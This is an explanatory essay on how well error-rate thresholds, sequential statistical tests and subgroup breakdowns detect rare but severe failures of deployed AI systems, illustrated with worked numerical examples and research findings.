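# Do Aggregate Metric Thresholds Detect Rare but Severe AI Failures?

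## What are metric-based triggers, and what makes a failure rare and severe?

A metric-based trigger is a rule that starts a predefined response when a measurement of a running system crosses a threshold. Companies that run websites have long used such rules to detect slow pages and failed requests. Companies that run AI systems adopted the practice, and track the share of wrong predictions, the average score that a grader gives to answers, or the share of users who press the thumbs-down button. When a metric crosses its threshold, software alerts an engineer, retrains the model on newer data, or restores an earlier version. These are aggregate metrics, meaning that each summarises many outputs. That makes them easy to monitor, but a rule based on them may not detect a failure that injures or kills one user in a million.

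### The parts of a threshold trigger

Much of the vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping large online services running. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook on the subject, describes a threshold trigger that alerts the engineer on duty when more than 0.1% of requests fail and the rate stays that high for an hour. The metric is the share of requests that fail, and the window is the period over which software computes it, here one minute. The baseline is what the operator compares the metric with, here a target that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days, which makes the threshold 0.1%. The hour is a separate condition, the time the metric must stay above the threshold before the alert is sent. The response is a message to the engineer's pager. For a machine learning model, the baseline is often less firm than a target.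 It may be the data on which developers trained the model, or a past period in which the model worked well.

The hour-long rule responds too slowly to severe failures and can miss intermittent ones. A 99.9% target over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of total failure, which engineers call the error budget. If the service fails completely, the rule takes an hour to trigger an alert, just as it would if 0.2% of requests failed, and by then the outage has used 140% of the month's budget. A single minute below the error threshold also restarts the hour. Google describes a service under a similar rule, with a ten-minute duration, that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. No alert ever fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

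Dropping the duration and averaging over ten minutes makes the alert fast enough to detect a total outage in 0.6 seconds. But the rule can also fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its monthly target. Engineers measure this trade-off with precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, so low precision means false alarms. Recall is the share of significant events that set off an alert, so low recall means missed events. Engineers also care about detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and the trigger firing, and about how long an alert keeps firing after the problem ends. According to Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, no setting makes all of these perfect without overwhelming the team with alerts.

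Google's preferred compromise is to track how fast failures use up the error budget over several time windows at once. It suggests paging someone when 2% of the 30-day budget is used within an hour or 5% within six hours, and filing a ticket for the next working day when 10% is used within three days. This is a sensible design for web services because it prompts a fast response to large outages and a slower one to small ones. However, Google defines a significant event as one that consumes a large fraction of the error budget. A rule can therefore have perfect recall, detecting every significant event, without alerting anyone to a single failed request, however much that failure harmed the person who made the request.

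The same chapter discusses a similar problem in services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour, a 99.9% target allows seven failures a month, and one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget. Google notes that whether one failure justifies paging someone depends on its impact. If requests are valuable one-off events, it may make sense to investigate every failure, but the alert comes too late to prevent the loss.

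### Why engineers keep alerts few and simple

Reliability engineers have learned from experience to resist adding more alert rules just to avoid missing something. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says that each page takes up valuable employee time, and warns that people who receive too many begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. Its main example is Bigtable, a storage service inside Google. The team had based its alerts on the mean performance of a synthetic test client, and the slowest 5% of requests caused large swings in that mean. This set off so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the few problems that did affect users.

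The team responded by switching off the email alerts and temporarily judging the service by its 75th percentile response time, the time within which three quarters of requests finish. This gave the engineers enough respite to repair the underlying faults. It was a good decision for a storage service with a known slowness problem. But the slowest quarter of requests could get much slower without changing the 75th percentile, so the measure would not suit an operator whose worst cases are the dangerous ones.

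Google also advises teams to consider removing alerting rules that they rarely exercise, which for some teams means less than once a quarter. Under this guideline, a detector for a failure that happens once in two years would be a candidate for removal. Google does exempt narrow security audits from its ban on alerts for things that merely seem "a bit weird". Still, practitioners tend to favour rules that fire fairly often and lead to an obvious repair.

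### Retraining, rollback and canary releases

An alert leaves the decision to a person. Retraining and rollback change the system itself, and an operator can automate either.

A retraining trigger starts training the model again on newer data when a metric crosses its threshold. Operators use it to counter drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, shoppers' habits might change, so that a model that forecasts grocery demand begins to order too much of one item and too little of another.

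To compute an error rate, the operator has to know the right answers, which can take a while to arrive. An advertiser usually learns within minutes whether somebody clicked. A bank may wait one to three months for a customer to dispute a charge, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. The label delay is the time between an output and learning whether it was right or harmful. A trigger that depends on labels cannot have a detection delay shorter than the label delay. Many operators therefore watch substitutes that they can measure at once, such as drift in the inputs. But whether the inputs have drifted does not establish whether the outputs have got worse.

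Rollback means withdrawing a new model or configuration and restoring the previous one. It suits software well because, in Google's experience, most incidents follow a release of new code or settings. It works best with a canary release, in which the operator first sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. AI companies have adopted this method. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* mentions that engineers first deploy Claude model changes to small canary groups.

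Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a defect makes 20% of requests fail and the canary receives 5% of traffic. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which an engineer could mistake for noise. The defect is obvious when the canary is compared directly with the old version. The operator still has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, because a strict limit leads to rolling back good releases and a loose one lets bad releases through.

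A footnote restricts this calculation to availability and leaves out the impact of incidents "such as a data leak". This restriction matters because sending 5% of traffic to a new version limits how many requests can fail, but not how much damage a single failure can do.

Little has been documented about how well metric-based triggers work for AI systems in daily use, even for detecting ordinary decline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, more than half of them from outside the academic literature, including many websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Threshold checks were among the most common ways of detecting a problem. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The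 automated responses were mainly retraining and guardrails, which are filters that block or alter a single unacceptable output whether or not an average has changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST after three workshops and a review of 87 papers, also concludes that best practices and validated methods are at an early stage.

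### Frequency and severity

An error rate is the number of failed outputs divided by the total number of outputs, *n*. A misspelt name and a fatal instruction therefore each add 1/*n* to the rate. An operator could weight each failure by its severity, but someone would first have to find the failure and judge how severe it was.

Web engineers can partly avoid this problem. Google suggests sorting requests into classes by importance, for example with a target of 99.99% for logging in and 99% for background checks whose failure users hardly notice. This works because engineers know the type of request before anything goes wrong. A chatbot receives recipe questions and messages from people in crisis through the same text box, so the operator needs another model to sort them, and that model also makes mistakes.

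Frequency and severity can therefore come apart, and four cases cover most of what an operator has to worry about.

A failure can be common and mild. For example, after an update, a customer-service assistant might give padded, slightly outdated answers in one conversation out of twenty. Engineers designed thresholds to catch this kind of broad decline.

A failure can be concentrated in one group. For example, a speech recogniser might work well for nearly everyone but make errors five times as often for speakers of one regional dialect, who make up 2% of its users.

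A rare severe failure occurs in a tiny share of uses and causes grave harm each time. For example, a health chatbot might tell one user in a million to take a fatal dose of a common painkiller.

Some harms have no metric. For example, users of a companion chatbot might rate every conversation highly while some of them gradually stop seeing their friends. Such a harm may be common, but the operator has no metric that would record it. Rao and colleagues list defining metrics for beneficial effects on people as one of the open challenges of monitoring. If nobody has agreed how to measure a benefit, its loss will not trigger an alert.

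The cases can overlap. A fatal answer about painkillers might go mostly to people who write in one language and stay unmeasured until somebody reads the conversation or a family complains.

### What one can fairly ask of a threshold

Some of the doubt about thresholds comes from the people who made them standard practice. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for products that were largely stateless web services, where each request is mostly independent of the others. They say Google's products now have "error budgets of zero" for some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, which must never occur. They want to prevent these losses because keeping them infrequent and repairing them quickly is not enough.

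The 0.1% rule is meant to catch broad decline, so missing one fatal answer among a million good ones doesn't make it a bad rule. Thresholds might still catch rare, severe failures in two ways. The failures might move the metric past the threshold by themselves, depending on how many there are and how noisy the metric is. Or the fault behind them might also cause many milder failures that set off the trigger, and the rollback would then remove the dangerous ones too. The second possibility counts in favour of thresholds, because a botched release often breaks several things at once.

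But that happens only if the software counts the milder symptoms as failures. One of Google's examples of a fault is a release that loses the access rules, so the server grants every request and anyone can read private files. Each of those requests succeeds, so the error rate does not rise.

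## How much does a rare failure move an aggregate metric?

If the software counts every severe failure as an error, unlike the server that lost its access rules, the average error rate rises in proportion to the share of requests the fault affects. For a rare fault, this rise is much smaller than the normal day-to-day variation.

### The dilution formula

Let *w* be the share of requests that a new fault affects. The error rate among those requests rises from *a* to *b*, while the error rate among all other requests stays at *c*. The overall error rate was *wa* + (1 − *w*)*c* before the fault, and it is *wb* + (1 − *w*)*c* afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the unaffected requests:

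shift in the average = *w* × (*b* − *a*)

The error rate in a group of requests can rise by at most 100 percentage points. A fault therefore cannot raise the average error rate by more than the share of requests it affects, however severe the failures are.

Suppose an assistant receives one million requests a day and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong, mostly in mild ways. The operator has set an alert at 2.5%, or 25,000 errors. After an update, the assistant recommends a fatal dose of a drug in response to ten requests a day, or 1 in 100,000, that it used to answer correctly. Here *w* is 0.00001 and *b* − *a* is 1. The ten severe failures raise the daily total to 20,010 errors and the error rate from 2.000% to 2.001%.

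Triggering the alert would still take another 4,990 errors. Severe failures alone could trigger it only if they became 500 times as common, affecting one request in 200. An operator could increase *w* by computing the rate for a narrower group of requests, but would have to know beforehand which group matters.

### Ten failures against a day's random variation

Lowering the threshold does not help much, because the daily number of errors also varies by chance. If each request fails independently with a probability of 2%, the daily number of errors has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140, or 0.014 percentage points of the error rate. The ten severe failures are one fourteenth of that standard deviation.

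Suppose the operator lowers the alert threshold to 2.023%. A healthy assistant exceeds this by chance on one day in twenty, which causes about 18 false alarms a year. If the fault is present every day, the alert fires on 5.8% of days, or about 21 times a year. An engineer who responds to one of these alerts has more than 20,230 errors to look through, about ten of which are severe.

Real traffic usually varies more than this, because the questions people ask change with the news, the season and the day of the week. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much a metric moves when the model's relationship to outcomes stays the same. The model predicts which American mortgage borrowers will repay early, and the metric was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a borrower who did repay early above one who did not. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments,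 but randomly redrew which loans were repaid early, using a fixed link between the model's score and early repayment. For a model retrained every January, the redrawn data reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUC between 2004 and 2015, and 70% between 2016 and August 2025. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 57–100% and 48–100%, but most of the variation seems to have come from chance and from changes in the pool of loans.

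### How many requests it takes to see the shift

Averaging over more days reduces the noise, so a lasting shift of 0.001 points will eventually be detectable. Hypothesis testing can be used to calculate how long this takes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring medical AI with such tests. An operator can test whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance since deployment, or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. The 2.5% alert is a rule of the second kind, but without any statistical guarantee. Dolin and colleagues consider predictive models, not chatbots, but the arithmetic is the same for any error rate.

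Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations of the normal curve. The number of labelled requests needed, meaning requests for which somebody has established whether the answer was right, is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 1.2 billion

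At a million requests a day, that is about 3.3 years of traffic. By then the assistant would have given about 12,000 people a fatal dose recommendation. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, a failure that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many requests to detect.

| Share of requests with the new failure | New failures a day | Error rate | Labelled requests needed | Time at full traffic |
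|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3.0% | 1,400 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.1% | 123,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.01% | 12 million | 12 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2.001% | 1.2 billion | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.0001% | 121 billion | 330 years |

Only the failure in the first row would trigger the 2.5% alert. A test could detect a failure in 1 of 1,000 requests within three hours, but the alert would never fire because the error rate would stay at 2.1%. An operator could fix that by choosing a better threshold, but no threshold would help much to detect the failures in the last two rows.

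The calculation also favours the operator by assuming that they know the old error rate exactly and that every request is labelled. If the operator has to estimate that rate from past traffic, the test needs about 2.4 billion labelled requests from before the fault and as many again from after it. An operator who labels 10,000 requests a day, which is already a lot of work, would need more than 300 years to collect 1.2 billion. If the test did succeed, it would establish only that the error rate had risen by 0.001 points.

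### The rule of three

Much of the difficulty comes from counting ten severe failures together with 20,000 mild errors. A reviewer who looks only for severe failures can learn something from a much smaller sample.

If the true rate of severe failure is *p*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. So if a reviewer finds no severe failures in *n* cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases with no severe failures, while the test on the average needs about 4,000 times as many cases.

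At one minute per case, 300,000 cases would take one reviewer 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. The bound applies only to the model version and kind of traffic that the reviewer sampled, so a substantial update requires a new review. For a service with a million requests a day, a rate just below 1 in 100,000 still allows almost ten severe failures every day. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which deals with certifying the safety of AI agents, bounds based on zero failures are classical, and researchers had established by 1993 that demonstrating a very small failure probability by testing takes very many trials.

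The same limits apply to the safety tests that AI companies run before a release. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean results, so AdvBench is large enough for that. But even 520 clean results only show that the rate is below 0.57%. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, even a test with 100,000 prompts will find no failures 37% of the time.

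Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. If none of them produces a failure, the odds that the failure occurs at a given rate, rather than at half that rate, fall by at least half only if the given rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. The assistant's fault occurs at a rate just below this. Kaur argues that safety tests still work well for common failures. Testers who search deliberately for a failure can also learn much more from each attempt than from a random prompt, provided their method often succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones.

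### Cumulative-sum charts

The figure of 1.2 billion applies when an operator fixes a sample size, waits for the data and tests once. Better methods update the evidence continuously. One of the oldest, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, dates from 1954 and adds up excesses too small to detect on any single day.

For the assistant, the operator could choose a reference value of 20,005 errors a day, halfway between the normal number and the number with the fault. At the end of each day, software subtracts 20,005 from the day's errors and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. The alarm fires when the total exceeds a value called the control limit. Without the fault, the total tends to fall by five a day and keeps returning to zero, but with the fault it tends to rise by five a day.

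The resets prevent a long healthy period from cancelling out the evidence of a recent fault. They have the same effect as computing the sum from every possible starting day and keeping the largest. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, define their charts as this maximum because nobody knows in advance when a model will begin to fail.

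The chart shortens the detection delay from 3.3 years. If the operator sets the control limit to give one false alarm every ten years on average, a standard approximation gives a mean delay of about 640 days. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, the delay falls to about 173 days. The assistant would still produce roughly 6,400 severe failures before detection in the first case and 1,700 in the second.

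These results depend on complete labels and a baseline that stays steady to within a few errors a day, which is unrealistic for most services. The total climbs by five a day, against random variation of about 140 a day. If harder questions during exam season produced ten extra mild errors a day, the chart would respond the same way as it does to the fatal advice.

Feng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration, compared several CUSUM charts in simulations of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They made the model worse for all patients, or for a group of 35% or 40% of them. One kind of chart tracked average accuracy, and another looked for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients. The second kind consistently detected the decline better, and its advantage tended to be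 larger when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients. Even the narrowest decline affected 35% of patients, a far larger share than 1 request in 100,000.

### Anytime-valid tests

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps to that rate only if the operator runs it once. Repeating it every day adds a new chance of a false alarm each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, using a conventional test designed for a 10% error rate. The test kept to 10% when applied once, but soon exceeded it when reapplied as data came in.

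They introduced a method for monitoring deployed models that avoids this problem. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid because their guarantees hold however often the operator looks and whenever the monitoring stops.

The operator first uses a labelled sample from before deployment to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the model's normal error rate. The operator also chooses a tolerance, which is the largest rise in the error rate they are willing to ignore. After each new labelled output, software calculates a lower estimate of the current average error rate that is cautious enough to hold at all times at once. The alarm fires when this lower estimate exceeds the upper estimate plus the tolerance. As long as the true rise stays within the tolerance, the probability that the alarm will ever fire is at most a level the operator chooses, such as 5%, even if the data drift gradually.

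However, both estimates have to be precise. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a sample of 1,000 labelled cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the normal error rate. They wanted to detect drops in accuracy of more than 5 points, so this uncertainty was acceptable, but it is 2,500 times as large as the shift that the assistant's fault causes.

Later work often builds these tests as bets. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has exceeded its permitted error rate. After each output, software multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(loss − limit). The loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the limit is the permitted error rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. Each error increases the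 wealth, and each correct answer reduces it a little. If the model stays within its limit, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

Suppose the operator sets the assistant's limit at exactly 2% and somehow knows the best bet in advance. The best bet is tiny because the true error rate is only 2.001%. Each error multiplies the wealth by about 1.0005, and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.99999. The wealth takes about 1.2 billion requests to reach 20, the same number the fixed test needs.

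This is because the best bet shrinks along with the shift. Timans and colleagues find that the delay is inversely proportional to the sizes of both the bet and the violation, so with the best bet, the delay grows with the square of the dilution. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) also show that their method's expected delay grows as the gap between the old and new average losses shrinks.

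Sequential tests save time mainly when the change is large. An operator who planned a fixed test for a 0.001-point shift would have to wait more than three years for the result, even if a much larger shift occurred in the meantime, whereas a sequential test can detect a broad decline within minutes. A formula in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a detection delay of about 2,100 labelled requests, or three minutes of the assistant's traffic, for a rise from 2% to 3%. For a rise from 2% to 2.001%, it gives 1.2 billion requests.

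A fault that appears late takes even longer to detect. If the model has worked well for a year, the gambler may have lost most of the wealth by the time the fault appears. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any test fires. This weakens the guarantee because a false alarm will now happen eventually, though for tests at the 5% level it will take at least 20 steps on average.

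Xu used restarts of this kind on the mortgage data, where a step is a month, to detect changes in how strongly the model's scores relate to early repayment. Xu left one model unchanged after 2015 and monitored it from January 2016, and the alarm came in April 2018. Nobody knows exactly when the relationship changed, so the detection delay is unknown.

Late or scarce labels also limit monitoring. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns risk decisions whose outcomes become known late, says that anytime-valid methods suit continuous monitoring but that nobody had yet applied them to judging evidence for governance. To reduce the number of true labels needed, Zhang and colleagues had another AI model label most of the outputs and used a small set of true labels to correct that model's bias.

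The test used a small language model that answered questions. From step 200 onwards, it included questions the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The proposed method raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the true labels. With better labelling models, the alarm came earlier, at about step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

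This helps detect a broad decline, but it would help much less with the fatal advice unless the labelling model could recognise it. If that model labelled the dangerous answers as acceptable, only the true labels could correct the mistake, and a random sample of those would include one dangerous answer per 100,000 labels.

The tolerance matters more than any of these refinements. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it raises the average loss by less than the tolerance, and their test sensibly ignores benign shifts because retraining a model for every trivial change would be expensive. But with a baseline of 2% and an alert at 2.5%, the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, so a fault that adds 0.001 points is benign by definition. Even with unlimited data and perfect labels, the test would work as designed and raise no alert if the assistant recommended ten fatal doses a day.

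### Where a threshold succeeds

An ordinary threshold quickly and reliably detects the kind of failure in the first row of the table. If the assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, it makes about 1,250 errors an hour. With a one-hour window, the 2.5% alert fires at 1,042 errors. The gap is six times the hourly standard deviation, so the alert almost certainly fires within about an hour of the rise. At the normal 2% rate, the assistant makes about 833 errors an hour and practically never triggers the alert by chance.

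A threshold can also catch severe failures that come in a burst. If a faulty update makes the assistant recommend fatal doses in 1% of all requests for an hour, the resulting 417 or so severe failures bring the hourly error rate to 3% and set off the alert. Over a whole day, the same failures would raise the rate only to 2.04%, so the error rate has to be measured over a window about as short as the burst.

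Very short windows can catch a cluster of failures, but they also produce many false alerts. If all ten daily failures happened in the same minute, when about 694 requests arrive, that minute's error rate would be about 3.4%, above the 2.5% threshold. But with so few requests, a healthy assistant also exceeds the threshold by chance in about one minute out of six, or more than 200 times a day.

Milder errors with the same cause can also trigger the alert, but only if there are many of them. The fault behind the ten fatal recommendations would have to cause 4,990 milder errors as well, about 500 for each fatal one, to bring the day's total to 25,000. If an update cut off one answer in a hundred halfway through and, far less often, garbled a dose, the cut-off answers would trigger the alert within about an hour.

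## Do disparity metrics and subgroup breakdowns find what the average hides?

An operator who knows which users or requests are at risk can measure their error rate separately, so that the rest of the traffic doesn't dilute a change. A subgroup breakdown reports the same metric for each group, and a disparity metric compares the groups' results as a ratio or a difference. Both are mainly used to find unfair treatment, but they can also reveal a severe failure sooner if it mostly affects one group.

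### Ratios and differences

The selection-rate ratio comes from US employment law. A selection rate is the share of applicants whom an employer hires or shortlists. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact when the rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a model shortlists 20% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants. The ratio is 0.75, so a trigger set at 0.8 fires. If the model shortlisted 17% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.85 and the trigger would not fire.

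The rule may not remain in force for long. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional, though Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An operator can use the ratio for monitoring whatever its legal status.

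Operators can compute selection rates from the model's decisions alone, without waiting for labels. But the ratio of these rates doesn't show whether the decisions were right, so operators also use the difference in error rates, which does require labels. If the assistant gets 4% of one group's requests wrong and 2% of everyone else's, the difference is 2 percentage points, and a trigger set at 1 point fires. In medicine, it makes sense to compute the difference separately for missed diseases and false alarms, because they cause different harms.

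The four-fifths rule is far too lenient for a system that is usually right. In the same example, the assistant answers 96% of the group's requests correctly and 98% of everyone else's. The group's error rate is twice as high, which most operators would want to investigate, but the ratio of the two accuracy rates is 0.98. That ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the group's error rate exceeded 21.6%.

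### A group with 1% of the traffic

Suppose 1% of the assistant's million daily requests, or 10,000, are in one language. At the normal error rate of 2%, about 200 of them get wrong answers each day. An update then doubles the error rate for that language to 4%, so about 400 get wrong answers. The overall error rate rises only to 2.02%, well below the 2.5% alert threshold.

The group's daily error count has a standard deviation of about 14, so 200 extra errors are very unlikely to be chance. With the same settings as before (a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power), a test on the group alone needs about 390 labelled requests, which arrive within an hour. The same test on all traffic would need about 3 million requests, which take three days to arrive.

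Suppose instead that all ten of the assistant's daily fatal dose recommendations go to this group. They occur in 1 in 1,000 of the group's requests and raise its error rate from 2% to 2.1%. The test takes about 12 days on this group's traffic, compared with 3.3 years on all traffic.

An operator could also group requests by topic. If one request in 1,000 is about medicine doses, the ten fatal answers make up 1% of those requests, and the test takes a day and a half.

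| Monitored requests | Requests a day | Error rate with the fault | Labelled requests needed | Time | Severe failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.001% | 1.2 billion | 3.3 years | 12,000 |
| One language | 10,000 | 2.1% | 123,000 | 12 days | 120 |
| Dose questions | 1,000 | 3% | 1,400 | 1.4 days | 14 |

This large improvement is the best argument for using breakdowns to detect rare severe failures. It depends on testing the accumulated data, because a daily threshold of 2.5% on the language group would fire at 250 errors, but the fault raises the expected number only to 210.

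It also depends on choosing the right group. If the ten fatal answers were spread evenly over all languages, this group would receive one every ten days, and testing the group would take about 330 years, a hundred times as long as testing all traffic.

Labels are the other constraint. An operator who labels 10,000 randomly chosen requests a day gets only 100 from the language group, so the wait grows from 12 days to more than three years. Labelling only that group's requests brings the wait back to 12 days but leaves no labels for the other groups.

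### Small groups and many tests

Small groups produce false alarms. Suppose a model shortlists 20% of the majority, and a minority group of 50 applicants has exactly the same true chance of selection. If the model shortlists seven or fewer of them instead of the expected ten, the group's selection rate is at most 14%, and the ratio of its rate to the majority's falls below four-fifths. A trigger based on the ratio alone would therefore fire in about 19% of hiring rounds, even though the model treats both groups alike. With 500 applicants in the group, the figure falls to about 1%.

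The same trigger can miss real disparities. If the true selection rate for the 50 applicants is 14%, which is 70% of the majority's, then about 40% of the time the model will still shortlist eight or more of them and the trigger won't fire.

Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. An operator who tests 100 groups every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gets about five false alarms a day. If the groups are independent, fewer than one day in a hundred passes without one. The operator could instead test each group at 0.05%, which limits the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5% a day. But the test on the language group would then take about 34 days instead of 12 to detect the failure, and about 340 people would receive the fatal advice in that time.

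Dolin and colleagues suggest that operators with many monitors use methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods usually require less evidence for each alarm than methods that limit the chance of any false alarm, but the operator must accept that a known share of investigations will be wasted.

Feng and colleagues compare three things an operator could monitor in their hospital readmission model: average performance, performance in named groups, and whether the risk predictions are too extreme for any group. The average is the easiest to interpret, but it can stay the same while performance in individual groups varies. Monitoring named groups requires a threshold for each, and collecting enough data to set those thresholds may delay deployment. The check for extreme predictions is so sensitive that a very small group can set it off, and an alarm may mean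 that the model was badly calibrated from the start, rather than that it has got worse.

The model also affects the outcomes it predicts. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients the model rates as high-risk, some of those patients will stay out of hospital as a result, and the model's correct warnings about them will look like errors. If one group gets more follow-up than another, this will also distort the measured difference in error rates.

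### Hidden stratification

A subgroup breakdown can only cover groups that somebody has defined and recorded. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the relevant groups are not recorded in the data. They use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance, and they looked for such subsets in three ways.

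One way was to label more categories in advance. For a model that detects hip fractures, a radiologist sorted the test images by type of fracture. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Both differences were statistically significant, though the model missed only about seven fractures in the first group and about four in the second.

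Another way was to look for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist examined a widely studied chest X-ray model, developed with a dataset of 112,120 images, and noticed that when it missed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the image often showed no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a patient who has one is already receiving care, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

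The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected the cases with a drain, which made up 80% of the total. A hospital that looked only at this figure would not have known that the model performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

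The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically. They used an algorithm to cluster cases with similar features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a person examining the clusters could have spotted the problem. On bone and joint X-rays, the model did poorly on cases of degenerative joint disease, but the method barely separated them from the rest. They made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

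Each approach can miss rare severe failures. Labelling in advance covers only the categories someone thought of, and people reviewing mistakes may not recognise the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were particularly worried that reviewers would overlook groups that are rare but have many errors.

Later work in medicine has found similar problems. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, models reading mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This held after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so a breakdown by race would not have pointed to the cause. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that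 such failures often come to light only when audits break results down by factors such as tumour stage, specimen type or scanner.

### Searching for unnamed groups

Checking every group soon becomes impractical. With ten attributes that take five values each, there are almost 10 million combinations, and each needs its own labelled cases. Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a way to find the worst group without checking them all. The method measures the model's performance on a few groups, predicts which remaining group is likely to be worst, measures that group next, and repeats.

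Ha tried this on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The search found the worst-performing group after measuring about 100. It assumes that groups with similar attributes have similar error rates, so a failure confined to one unusual combination of attributes would be harder to find.

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) instead monitors every combination of attributes that covers at least 1% of the data. On the same census data, this produced 192,099 overlapping groups. The software raises an alarm if any group's accuracy in a recent window differs from its accuracy in an earlier one by more than five standard errors. The limit is this strict because a conventional limit of two would flag thousands of groups by chance.

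The method was tested by reversing the correct answers for some members of randomly chosen groups. It missed 15% of these changes, while six methods that monitor only overall accuracy missed 25% to 46%. In runs without a change, the method raised a false alarm 1.6% of the time. Nearly every method detected changes that affected at least 10% of the data, so the advantage came from the smaller groups.

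This is good evidence that monitoring groups separately catches declines that the average hides, but only large ones. A group with 1% of the census data has only about 40 people in each window. Its accuracy would have to fall from 85% to below 40% for the drop to exceed the limit of five standard errors. A failure that affects one case in 1,000 would usually not occur even once in such a window.

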